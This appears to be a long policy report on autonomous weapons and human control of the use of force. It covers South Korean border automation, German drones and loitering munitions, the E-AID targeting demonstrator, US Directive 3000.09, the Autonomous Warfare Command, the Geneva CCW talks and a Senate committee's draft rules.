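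In September 2024 the government hosted a summit in Seoul on military artificial intelligence. About 60 countries, including South Korea, endorsed a document that called for appropriate human involvement and for human judgement and control over the use of force. South Korea also endorsed a set of principles at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026. Neither document is legally binding or requires a person to approve each shot. The country's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since January 2026, exempts systems that serve only national defence or security.

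A shortage of soldiers has kept pushing the army towards more automation. In March 2023 the defence ministry made guarding the border with artificial intelligence a central part of its reform plan. Kim and colleagues put the cost of upgrading the fence between 2023 and 2026 with better cameras and sensors and video-analysis software at about 480 billion won. Yang had earlier reported a plan for 270 billion won, starting in 2025, so the project had either grown or come to include more equipment.

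The new software is meant to distinguish people from animals more reliably, which should reduce false alarms. The army had begun trials some years before. Dominguez and Cazalet (2021) reported that it would test a robot on rails and a system that analysed video and sound, each for six months. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy analysis for the AI-based Scientific Border Security System based on Radar*, studied a radar that one division was using in bad weather because the existing system detects less in rain and fog. An officer told Yang in 2021 that nobody in the division due to receive one of the new systems understood what it was or how it worked. Without that understanding, soldiers would find it hard to judge when to doubt the computer.

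Kwon and colleagues go further, proposing to cut the border force from about ten divisions (some 100,000 soldiers) to two. Robots would patrol the guard posts, and remote-controlled weapons would cover the main approaches. They estimate that this would free 80 per cent of the soldiers for other duties. One or two people in each control room would be enough if false alarms fell to zero.

Any outdoor sensor is likely to produce some false alarms, and a single night with many of them could overwhelm the few people on duty. One of the models for the plan is Israel's barrier around Gaza, which has remote-controlled guns. On 7 October 2023, about four months after the paper appeared, Hamas used small drones to knock out cameras, communications and some of those guns, and its fighters broke through in many places. If the Korean plan kept human approval for each shot, an attack on the links would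 stop the guns from firing. Letting the guns fire on their own when a link failed would avoid this, but the first people they shot might be defectors.

The army has also tested mobile robots. Dominguez and Rovery (2021) reported that a six-wheeled surveillance vehicle that could carry weapons was about to enter full development. Hyundai Rotem delivered two remote-controlled vehicles after a six-month trial along the fence and in the zone, according to Jeong's *Hyundai Rotem Finalizes Delivery of Korea's First Multipurpose Unmanned Vehicle to Military*. In August 2024 the army sent a walking robot to its special forces and one division at the front for another six-month trial (Daum, *Army deploys four-legged counterterrorism robot for test operations*).

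In July 2026 the government chose Hanwha Aerospace, successor to the company that built the SGR-A1, to supply the Arion-SMET unmanned vehicle. OECD's *South Korea Selects Hanwha Aerospace for Military AI Unmanned Ground Vehicle Project* (2026) lists its tasks as supply transport, reconnaissance and casualty evacuation. Two months earlier, Hyundai Rotem had won contracts for software that would let soldiers direct several unmanned vehicles and robots in ordinary language, according to OECD's *Hyundai Rotem Advances Military Unmanned Systems with AI Command Technology* (2026). If the army later arms such vehicles, it will have to decide how much a spoken order covers, because an operator who tells a robot to guard a ridge has not yet agreed to shoot anyone who walks along it.

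## German combat drones, base defence and the refusal of fully autonomous weapons, 1990 to 2026

In 2013, German governing parties began promising in their coalition agreements to oppose weapons that take the decision to attack away from people. South Korea's diplomats have said much the same, but not as part of an agreement to form a government. By 2013 the German armed forces, the Bundeswehr, had considered three drones for searching out and attacking targets, but they never fielded any. In 2026 the defence ministry ordered several thousand loitering munitions and said that a person would always control the attack.

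### Three drones that Germany did not field

In the 1980s the aircraft maker Dornier developed a small propeller-driven drone to attack air-defence radars. Soldiers would launch it towards an area where they expected enemy radars, and it would circle there until it picked up a signal, then dive at the source. It is an autonomous weapon by Work's test, like the American Tacit Rainbow missile, because the drone would select the radar itself within the area people had chosen.

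Dornier's programme ended in the early 1990s, at about the same time as Tacit Rainbow. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and united Germany had inherited Soviet-made radars from the East German army. The programme more likely ended because Germany had lost its expected enemy than because anyone objected to a drone that picked its own target.

Rheinmetall's Taifun ("typhoon") was a more ambitious project for the German army. It was to fly behind enemy lines, search for tanks and artillery with a radar seeker, and dive on a vehicle that its software recognised. Like LOCAAS, it could not have identified which side a vehicle belonged to. The army gave up Taifun in the 2000s without buying it.

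The next plan, known by the German abbreviation WABEP, used two aircraft. An unarmed reconnaissance drone, the KZO, would find a target. An operator would then send the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition, and could watch its camera feed and call off the attack. The ministry considered the plan around 2010 but did not buy the Harop either.

The Bundeswehr also did without WABEP, although an operator would have selected the target and watched the attack. This makes it hard to explain all three outcomes by a German refusal to let machines choose targets.

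### MANTIS

In 2009 the Bundeswehr ordered an automatic gun system, MANTIS, to protect its camps in Afghanistan from rockets and mortar shells. Each system has six 35-millimetre guns, radars and a control room. The air force received the first one in 2012 but never sent the guns to Afghanistan. It later used MANTIS radars to warn a camp in Mali of attacks, and Germany has since given MANTIS guns to Slovakia.

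The radar detects a shell, and the computer works out its path and where it will land, then assigns guns to the shell and aims them. A soldier in the control room releases the guns to fire. Their rounds burst in front of the shell and throw a cloud of metal pellets into its path.

If a mortar shell is in the air for 30 seconds, the soldier might have 15 seconds to decide whether to fire, because the rest is needed to track the shell and hit it at a safe distance. As in a large missile raid, it is more realistic for the soldier to approve fire once for the whole attack than to decide separately about every shell.

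Approving fire quickly is less dangerous with MANTIS than with the Patriot, whose automatic mode has to distinguish missiles from friendly aircraft, because hardly any civilian object is as small as a mortar shell and flies in the same arc. The soldier can probably help most by knowing what else is or soon will be in the air, such as a helicopter about to take off across the line of fire. MANTIS also attacks objects and not people, although its pellets and any stray shells could hit someone when they fall.

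### What German policy forbids

In their 2013 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and the Social Democrats (SPD) promised to work for an international ban on fully automated weapons that take the decision to use force away from people. In 2018 the same parties rejected autonomous weapons outside human control. In their 2021 agreement, the SPD, the Greens and the Free Democrats rejected "lethal" autonomous weapons that are "completely" outside human control.

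The added words "lethal" and "completely" narrow the refusal. "Lethal" could exempt a system like MANTIS that shoots only at shells. "Completely" could exempt almost every other automated weapon, because somebody switches each one on and usually limits where it may operate. A government could argue that even Taifun was not completely outside human control, since an officer would have chosen its search area.

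German diplomats had already proposed a narrow definition of an autonomous weapon at the United Nations in 2018, when they described the ability to learn and develop self-awareness as an indispensable feature. A ban based on that definition would have prohibited no weapon in this history, because none has self-awareness.

The defence ministry described a stricter arrangement when it bought loitering munitions in February 2026. According to naanoo's *Haushaltsausschuss bewilligt Beschaffung von "Kamikazedrohnen"*, the ministry said that the munitions can find ground targets by themselves and show them to the operator, but attack only after someone releases them to do so, and that a human always keeps control. This amounts to approval for each engagement. However, the ministry was describing particular weapons, and a later minister could legally buy different ones.

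The coalition agreements and the ministry's wording also leave open how good the human decision has to be. An operator who presses a button after looking at a blurred picture for two seconds has approved the attack, just as much as one who studies the target for ten minutes and checks it with another unit.

### The dispute over armed drones

A remotely piloted drone does not break Germany's promise to reject fully autonomous weapons, because its crew decides when to fire each missile. Germans nevertheless argued for about ten years over whether to arm such drones. Supporters said an armed drone could watch over a patrol for hours and help it quickly in an ambush. Opponents feared that governments would use force more readily if their own soldiers were far from danger, and that remote control would be a step towards autonomy.

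In 2018 the German parliament, the Bundestag, approved the lease of Israeli Heron TP drones that could carry weapons, but did not approve the weapons. In December 2020 the SPD's leaders refused to approve arming the drones. Norbert Walter-Borjans, one of the party's two chairs, said that the line between protecting soldiers and killing by joystick was very thin. A year later the new coalition agreement, which the SPD signed, allowed armed drones. In April 2022 Bundestag committees approved 140 missiles for the Heron TP.

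The committees voted six weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, but the parties had changed their position before the invasion. The war probably had more influence on the later purchase of loitering munitions, since they became one of its most common weapons. *Nationale und internationale Regulierung bei dem Einsatz von KI-Technologie* (Otten, Hemmelgarn and colleagues, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions from the far-right AfD, calls the purchase remarkable after almost two decades in which governing coalitions had struggled with armed drones.

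IMI, a German research group critical of the military, complained that the purchase caused hardly any political debate about whether the Bundeswehr should have the drones, and that people were arguing instead about whether they worked.

### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

German developers built the Ethical AI Demonstrator (E-AID) to show what an operator would need to approve an attack responsibly. They built it for the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), a project by Germany, France and Spain to develop a fighter, drones to accompany it and a network to connect them. Jens Hälterlein, a media researcher, describes and criticises the demonstrator in *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (Bächle and Bareis, 2025).

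E-AID is a simulation, not a weapon. In one scenario, drones with sensors search for enemy air defences, and recognition software marks what it finds on an aerial picture. The operator sees an identification number, a label and a probability for each object.

Selecting an object opens a window with more details. In Hälterlein's example, the software gives an 83 per cent probability that the object is a Pantsir-S1, a Russian air-defence vehicle. An enlarged picture has red boxes around two parts, labelled "cannon" and "radar". Green ticks appear beside "SIGINT", meaning intercepted signals, and "RoE", the rules of engagement, which set out when soldiers may attack. The operator can edit, review or investigate the result before confirming or rejecting it.

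Wolfgang Koch, a physicist who helped develop E-AID, expects this design to let an operator confirm the target by eye and see which features the software recognised. He also sees it as a way to train soldiers in *Innere Führung*, the Bundeswehr's principle that soldiers remain responsible citizens who act according to conscience.

Hälterlein doubts that it can do this. An operator who investigates every object loses the speed that was the reason for using the software, and one who doesn't has to trust the software. The red boxes show that the software found a radar and a cannon, but not why it identified those shapes as such, or why the two together make a Pantsir and not some other vehicle. Even specialists often cannot trace how a neural network reached such a result.

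His point about speed is strong if many objects need checking, but he overlooks that the software saves most time in searching. Finding two vehicles in a large area may take a person hours, and studying each for a minute uses little of the time saved. An operator also doesn't need to understand a neural network to catch its mistakes. Someone who knows what a Pantsir looks like can check the software's identification against the picture, if the picture is sharp enough.

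Intercepted signals could be even more useful, because they are evidence from a different sensor. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had almost no such evidence. But a green tick does not show the operator what signal was intercepted, when, or how precisely its source was located.

The tick beside the rules of engagement is more troubling because it presumably means the software has found the attack permissible, a judgement that should belong to the operator or a commander. Whether an attack is lawful can depend on who is standing near the vehicle, and a person who sees the question marked as settled has less reason to look.

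The probabilities are also easy to trust too much. The example has only two vehicles, whose labels are given probabilities of 83 and 79 per cent. If those figures are reliable and the two errors are independent, the chance that both labels are right is 0.83 × 0.79 ≈ 0.66, so at least one label is wrong in about one case out of three. Hälterlein adds that the percentages can be wrong, and that their precision may strengthen automation bias.

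A busy street would be much harder than this scene. The designers would probably have to set a threshold below which the software does not mark a vehicle. Suppose 200 vehicles are in view and four are air-defence vehicles. With a low threshold, the software might mark all four and 5 per cent of the other 196, which is about ten. At 30 seconds each, the operator needs seven minutes to check all 14. With a high threshold, the software might mark three of the air-defence vehicles and one other vehicle. The operator can check those in two minutes, but will probably never look at the fourth air-defence vehicle, which may then shoot down an aircraft.

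Hälterlein concludes that it seems wrong to hold the operator fully accountable for errors that people and software produce together. He also asks whether *Innere Führung* would require a soldier to refuse to press either button. His argument about blame is convincing, because the designers who set the threshold share responsibility for what the operator sees. But it does not show that the operator's check is useless. E-AID was never tried in combat, so nobody knows how many mistakes such a check would catch.

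A 2021 white paper for FCAS, which Hälterlein also discusses, allowed humans to be either "in the loop" or "on the loop", depending on the mission and the rules of engagement. It therefore did not require human approval for every attack, and an FCAS drone that attacked unless somebody vetoed it could have met the paper's standard.

### The end of the joint fighter

Germany and France gave up their joint fighter jet in June 2026 (Rinke, 2026, *Germany and France drop joint fighter jet project*). The jet was the centre of a programme worth about €100 billion that the two governments had started in 2017. According to 24 Chasa's *Франция и Германия се отказват от съвместния си проект за изтребител*, Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron concluded that the companies would not reach an agreement.

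The French company Dassault wanted control of the fighter's development, while Airbus, representing German and Spanish industry, wanted a more equal partnership. France also needed an aircraft that could land on a carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany did not. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to industrial disputes* reports that the German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, told French and German members of parliament in November that the companies were responsible, not the governments. He also said that contracts and organisation, which governments could have influenced, had received too little attention at the start.

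None of these explanations concerns human control of weapons. France and Germany still intend to work together on the combat cloud, the network that was to connect aircraft and drones. Software like that in E-AID could be part of such a network even without the fighter, so the question of what an operator sees before approving an attack remains relevant.

Germany may join the fighter project of Britain, Italy and Japan, or build an aircraft with other European partners under Airbus's leadership. Pistorius expects a decision by the end of March 2027, according to *Pistorius* (2026), an article on the aviation site aero.de.

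### The purchase of loitering munitions

In 2025 the Bundeswehr tested loitering munitions from two young German companies, Helsing and Stark Defence. On 25 February 2026 the Bundestag's budget committee approved a first order, worth about €540 million, for Helsing's HX-2 and Stark's Virtus. ZDFheute's *Haushaltsausschuss billigt Kamikaze-Drohnen für Bundeswehr* reports that the order covered several thousand munitions from each company and that the defence ministry wanted to buy a five-figure number eventually.

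The ministry had planned to spend up to €4.4 billion, but the committee capped the purchases at €1 billion for each company. It also required regular reports and decided to vote on every further order, even below the cap. Pistorius said that nobody knew whether drones would still dominate warfare in five years.

The committee approved a third supplier, Rheinmetall, on 15 April. A week later, the company signed a contract that included a first order of about €300 million for its FV-014 (Joint Forces News, *Bundeswehr Orders Rheinmetall FV-014 Loitering Munitions*, 2026). Andreas Schwarz, an SPD member of the committee, told Agence France-Presse that the whole programme would cost about €9 billion over several years (Space War).

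The munitions were unfinished when the ministry ordered them. taz's *Stark und Helsing erhalten Zuschlag* notes that the Bundeswehr classes them as ammunition, not aircraft, which makes them easier to certify. In 2013 the ministry had given up the Euro Hawk, a large unarmed reconnaissance drone, because certifying it to fly in European airspace would have cost too much.

Development, testing and preparation for service partly overlap for Germany's loitering munitions, as they did for the Sergeant York gun, which the Pentagon cancelled after receiving more than 60. The German ministry is better protected against that outcome. According to Defense Mirror's *Rheinmetall Likely to Receive German Army’s Euro 2.4 Billion Loitering Munitions Contract*, it can withdraw if a munition fails to qualify, and it chose three makers partly in case one could not reach mass production.

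Munitions already used in Ukraine still need tests for the Bundeswehr. It set its own requirements, so its versions differ from those Ukrainian forces use and no longer count as proven in combat, according to MOPO's *„Wichtiger Schritt“*. In November 2026 both the HX-2 and the Virtus passed live-fire tests, most of them at a Bundeswehr range in Meppen. CPM Defence Network's *VIRTUS und HX-2 schließen Hot-Strike-Kampagne erfolgreich ab* (2026) reports that each munition had to hit a given target and its warhead had to work. Full qualification was still under way. The Bundeswehr expected first deliveries for training before the end of the year, and a German brigade in Lithuania is to receive the munitions from 2027.

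A test against a given target measures whether the munition can hit it, but not how often the software proposes the wrong vehicle or how often an operator notices the mistake. Those two rates matter most for the ministry's promise of human control.

### Does approval still work when the link fails?

The committee's conditions cover money and reporting, while human approval is part of the ministry's description of how the munitions will operate. The Bundeswehr also mentions this approval in its description of the November tests, saying that the munition can stay over an area and find targets, and that it attacks after the operator decides.

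Janes reports Rheinmetall's claim that the FV-014 can fly for 70 minutes, so the operator can often wait for a better picture before approving a strike. Lack of time is therefore a weak argument against this approval. The number of operators matters more. If a brigade launches 60 munitions and each proposed target takes two minutes to check, the checks take 120 minutes of work in total. Two operators can do this if the targets appear evenly over an hour, but the brigade needs 24 if they all appear within five minutes.

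The radio link is a bigger problem. The FV-014 has a range of up to 100 kilometres, and an enemy will try to jam its signals. When Helsing presented the HX-2 in December 2024, it advertised that the munition could search for, re-identify and attack targets without a continuous data connection. The company also said that a human would stay "in or on the loop" for critical decisions, a phrase that could cover vetoing an attack as well as approving one.

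If the link breaks after an operator has approved an attack on a particular tank, and the munition keeps that tank in view, it is carrying out the operator's decision. If it has not yet found a target when the link breaks, the ministry's wording means that it may not attack.

The difficult case is a munition that loses sight of an approved target and then finds a similar vehicle. After two minutes, a tank driving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in an area of about 5.6 square kilometres. If another tank of the same model is in that area, the software may attack the wrong one, and approval for one target would then be applied to another, as with the Sergeant York. The ministry could prevent this by limiting how long an approval stays valid when the munition has no link, but that would make the munition easier to defeat by jamming.

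In March 2026, Otten and colleagues asked the government how German weapons would remain effective against drone swarms too large for meaningful human control. They also asked who would be responsible under international law if a software error led to an attack on civilians. For defence, the government could answer the first question by saying that a soldier may release fire against a whole attack, as with MANTIS. That answer would not justify letting German munitions choose vehicles by themselves, because a munition searching for a tank is much more likely to encounter civilians than a gun shooting at incoming drones.

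### The talks in Geneva

Germany has played a large part in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which also restricts mines. A German ambassador chaired the expert meetings of 2015 and 2016. In 2017 Germany and France proposed a political declaration that would not have been legally binding. By 2022 they and several other European states supported banning weapons completely outside human control and regulating other autonomous weapons.

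The United States has argued that the existing laws of war cover autonomous weapons. In 2023 it joined South Korea, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and Poland in proposing draft articles based on those laws. The articles would have banned autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, for example because they cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. They did not require a person to approve each attack. South Korea was therefore closer to the American position than to the demand for a new treaty, although it also said it wanted human control.

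These positions differ less in practice than in diplomacy. The German purchases, the safeguards on the South Korean Super aEgis II and the normal modes of American air defences all require a person to approve firing. The disagreement is about whether a government should bind itself to keep that requirement.

In November 2026 the CCW's members met for a review conference that could have started treaty negotiations. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports that the members' experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on whether it should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding one, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Germany was not among the seven, though this does not prove that it opposed negotiations.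 About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal.

The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some formal sessions had to be cancelled because Russia objected to the procedure, and that delegates argued over a few words until after 4 a.m. on the last night.

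The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the compromise a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted states to finish a treaty by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had supported negotiating an instrument in a General Assembly committee the month before.

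The new mandate requires the experts to draft something rather than just keep talking. But it doesn't resolve the main dispute, and the same countries can block a binding text in 2028.

Some observers and former military officials want states to prepare for talks outside the CCW, in a forum where no single country would have a veto. Governments negotiated the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines and the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions this way. Germany joined both, while the United States and South Korea joined neither.

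## The American rule on human judgement, 2012 to 2026

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, an internal Pentagon policy rather than a treaty or law. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed it in November 2012. It lets the armed forces build weapons that select their own targets if certain senior officials agree first. The Pentagon can rewrite the policy without a vote in Congress, and in June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered it to issue an update.

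### Why designers wanted guidance

In 2009 the US Air Force published a long-range plan that predicted its drones would become able to make combat decisions. The plan left political and military leaders to settle the legal and ethical questions before anyone authorised drones to do so. It did not specify whether the Pentagon would reject a weapon that selected its own targets, or who had the authority to accept one.

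Designers probably wanted guidance for two main reasons. Without it, they could spend years on a weapon that the Pentagon would then reject. The air force had spent about 15 years on the LOCAAS munition, and Work believes that the Pentagon's leaders gave it up because they feared it would attack the wrong targets. Designers could also be too cautious and avoid useful target-recognition software because they wrongly thought a rule forbade it.

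Paul Scharre led the group that drafted the directive. The directive set out for designers what every weapon with autonomous functions needed, which weapons could go through the normal purchasing process, and who had to approve the others.

### What the directive requires

The directive's central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". In 2018 American diplomats told a United Nations meeting that the right level could differ between weapons, situations and even functions of the same weapon. An automatic mode could therefore be appropriate for the Phalanx gun during a missile attack but not for a sentry gun.

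The directive also requires a weapon to finish an attack within the time its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get instructions from the operator. The directive sets no maximum time, so a commander could allow a search of ten minutes or ten hours.

The armed forces must test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy trying to defeat it. A test without decoys would not be enough, given how easily noisemakers fooled the German homing torpedoes of 1943. Changes to the software require further testing. The directive allows for some mistakes. In the 2023 text, the Department of Defense explains that minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it gives no figure for what is acceptable.

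Most autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before the forces receive them. Under the 2023 text, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest American officer, take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. The first review covers the design and the test plans, at a stage when cancelling the programme would still cost little. The second covers the test results, the training of operators and the final legal review.

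Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these reviews. Neither do supervised defences against sudden or massed attacks, or weapons, such as jammers, that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The directive does not apply to mines, and GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, lists the same exclusion for the older version. A new mine like CAPTOR might therefore avoid the senior review, even though it would select the submarine it attacked.

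The deputy secretary of defense can waive both senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the requirement of human judgement or the legal review that each service must conduct, because those rules are in other parts of the directive.

### What changed in 2023

Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, signed a new version of the directive in January 2023. It grew from 15 pages to 24 but imposed no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense, a trade publication. In its announcement, reprinted in ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), the Pentagon described the core as unchanged and said it had updated the directive partly because technology had advanced.

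A flow chart now shows which weapons need senior review, and a working group advises programme managers who are unsure. The rule now limits area as well as time. Weapons that use artificial intelligence must now also follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which include being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Other changes loosened the rule. The 2012 exemption for supervised defences covered bases and vehicles with people in them. The 2023 version extended it to defences for drones and uncrewed ships, so an exemption based on saving lives in the few seconds before a missile hits now also covers protecting equipment.

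The new text also omits the 2012 clause that barred semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned vehicles from choosing new targets after losing their radio link. The omission has limited effect, because a weapon designed to choose its own targets when the link fails would have an autonomous mode and would therefore need both senior reviews unless another exemption applied.

### No rule that a person must approve every attack

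The directive does not contain the phrase "human in the loop", though people often describe it as requiring one. Its senior reviews exist so that officials can approve weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. The directive does not require that a person be able to veto every such weapon's attacks, since supervised weapons are only one type of autonomous weapon. Officials could approve a missile that searched for targets without a radio link, provided that it stopped when its time ran out and met the other requirements.

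Official statements have added to the confusion. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The official was describing the Pentagon's practice rather than the directive's requirements, and did not explain which decisions are critical. The new targeting doctrine that Bloomberg was asking about describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it.

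### Two versions of a loitering munition

Suppose the army wants a loitering munition that can search 50 square kilometres in half an hour and destroy missile launchers 40 kilometres away. In one version the software picks a vehicle and attacks it, while in the other it sends the operator a picture and waits for approval. The first question in the directive's flow chart separates the two versions.

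| Question | Version that selects its own target | Version that waits for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Does an earlier approval cover it, or is it only semi-autonomous? | No | Yes, it is semi-autonomous |
| Is it a supervised defence of bases or crewed vehicles? | No | Does not arise |
| Is it a supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles? | No | Does not arise |
| Does it use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment? | No | Does not arise |
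| Result | Two senior reviews | Normal purchasing rules |

The version that waits for an operator's approval still needs testing, a legal review and a display its operators can understand. Officials also have to record why it needs no senior review. It would lose its exemption from that review if an operator could approve "any launcher in this valley", because a type of vehicle is not a specific target group. It would also lose the exemption if the army added a setting that let the munition attack by itself.

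In the first review of the version that selects its own target, officials would ask what risk it poses to other vehicles. Suppose its designers predict one false report for every 500 square kilometres searched. If 1,000 munitions each searched their full area, they would attack about 100 wrong objects. The officials might accept this risk in an empty desert but not near a town. If they approved the munition for the desert, the army would need a new review before using it somewhere substantially different.

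Tests would then have to support the prediction. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the munition makes no more than one error per 500 square kilometres, the army would need it to search about 1,500 square kilometres without a false report, which would take 30 full flights. If the officials wanted no more than one error per 50,000 square kilometres, the army would need 3,000 flights. It would probably rely on simulation instead, whose accuracy is limited by how well it models the ground and the enemy.

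At the second review, the officials would consider these results and how quickly programmers could correct a fault. If they refused, the army could not field the munition. The directive sets no deadline for their decision, so the version that waits for human approval to fire would probably reach the troops sooner. This gives designers a reason to keep human approval even though the directive does not require it.

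### What is known about the reviews

A 2019 Congressional Research Service report, quoted by Human Rights Watch, said that "no weapon system is known to have gone through" the senior review. When campaigners asked about this in January 2023, more than ten years after the directive took effect, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons.

Designers may have kept an operator in the sequence to avoid the review, in which case the rule restrained them even if officials never refused a weapon. The Pentagon may also have reviewed secret weapons. If so, outsiders cannot tell how strict the officials were or whether they rejected any. Congress has since required the Pentagon to send it reports on approvals and deployments of lethal autonomous weapons, but the reports need not be public.

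### Replicator

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to give the American forces several thousand cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's advantage in numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Hicks said that a person would always be responsible for the use of force. A commander can be responsible for a weapon that picks its own target, so she was not promising that someone would approve each attack.

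The plan's deadline and the number of drones it called for put pressure on the rule. If each of the two senior reviews took six months, together they would use half of a 24-month schedule. If 1,000 armed drones flew at once and one operator could handle five, the forces would need 200 operators, each with working radio links. A commander without enough operators or links would have a strong reason to ask for drones that could select their own targets.

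Hicks had set the deadline, and her office also allowed her to waive the senior reviews, which were an obstacle to meeting it. No waiver for Replicator is publicly known. According to press reports, the forces had received hundreds of systems by August 2025 rather than the thousands she had planned.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build and supply autonomous and robotic systems for all the services. He complained that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* reports that he said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system that adapts quickly.

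The command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it, led by Owen West, who took leave from running the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memorandum of 30 November set deadlines of 7 January 2027 for choosing the first permanent commander and 1 October 2027 for starting operations. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* says that the president can create the command under existing law, but the Senate must approve the commander, and some of the command's planned powers over money and purchasing may need legislation.

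In a letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, West and his deputy, Max Strasiser, wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the Pentagon buys in large numbers. Under the 2023 directive, competitions and exercises do not count as fielding, but use in combat does. An autonomous weapon that needs senior review must therefore pass the second review before the Pentagon can judge its performance in combat.

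If programmers change a weapon's software every few weeks to beat new enemy tactics, some changes may be large enough to require a new senior review. Small corrections would not, but the directive does not define exactly how large a change must be to require one. Officials in a hurry could treat a series of small updates as minor, even if together they produced a very different weapon.

Hegseth was already pressing for faster approvals of weapons against drones. On 28 September he ordered legal reviews of them within 10 days and told commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Many of these weapons are exempt from the senior review because they defend bases and vehicles and an operator supervises them. A 10-day review of a munition that searches for targets on the ground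 would leave much less chance of discovering a mistake that affected civilians.

### The presidential memorandum of June 2026

On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on artificial intelligence in national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews after that. The update was to ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. Trump did not specify whether the requirements for human judgement or senior review should change.

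The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), thought the memorandum could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), accused the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties. Giovanni Rocco of Americans for Responsible Innovation was more favourable, as the title of Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps* indicates. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, called for updating the definitions rather than completely rewriting them.

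No revised directive was publicly known by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have changed the directive without announcing it. A 2023 law requires it to notify Congress within 30 days of any change, but not to tell the public. The January 2023 text is the latest publicly known version and remains the best guide to the rule.

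### The Senate committee's text

On 10 June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft of the annual defence act for 2027 that would turn much of the directive into law. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the rules' main provisions. Operators would have to be able to supervise each system, intervene or end its operation, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses in one place. The text would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not forbid using AI to choose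 nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had wanted to ban.

The committee did not require approval for each attack, and it urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. But its text would be stricter than the directive. A missile like the old Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which nobody could contact after launch, would have difficulty meeting a requirement that operators be able to intervene. The effect would depend on whether the Pentagon could meet that requirement with a control that works only until an enemy jams the link.

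The records could be as useful as the power to intervene. When Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, investigators had to work out what the computer and the crew had each contributed. Records of near misses would also capture cases that accident reports leave out, such as an operator stopping a mistaken attack in time. However, the Pentagon would need staff to study them. Its test office, which would have to judge whether the weapons work as expected, faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

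These weapons rules are best read as a committee's proposal, because they bind the Pentagon only if they survive in the final act, which both houses of Congress have to pass. That act was still pending when National Law Review wrote about the committee's separate proposal for a robotics command, which was only in the Senate's draft. In their memorandum of 30 November, West and Strasiser were still planning for the possibility that Congress would not legislate for the command.

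### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, wanted a stricter limit than either the directive or the Senate text. The Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic refused two of them, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

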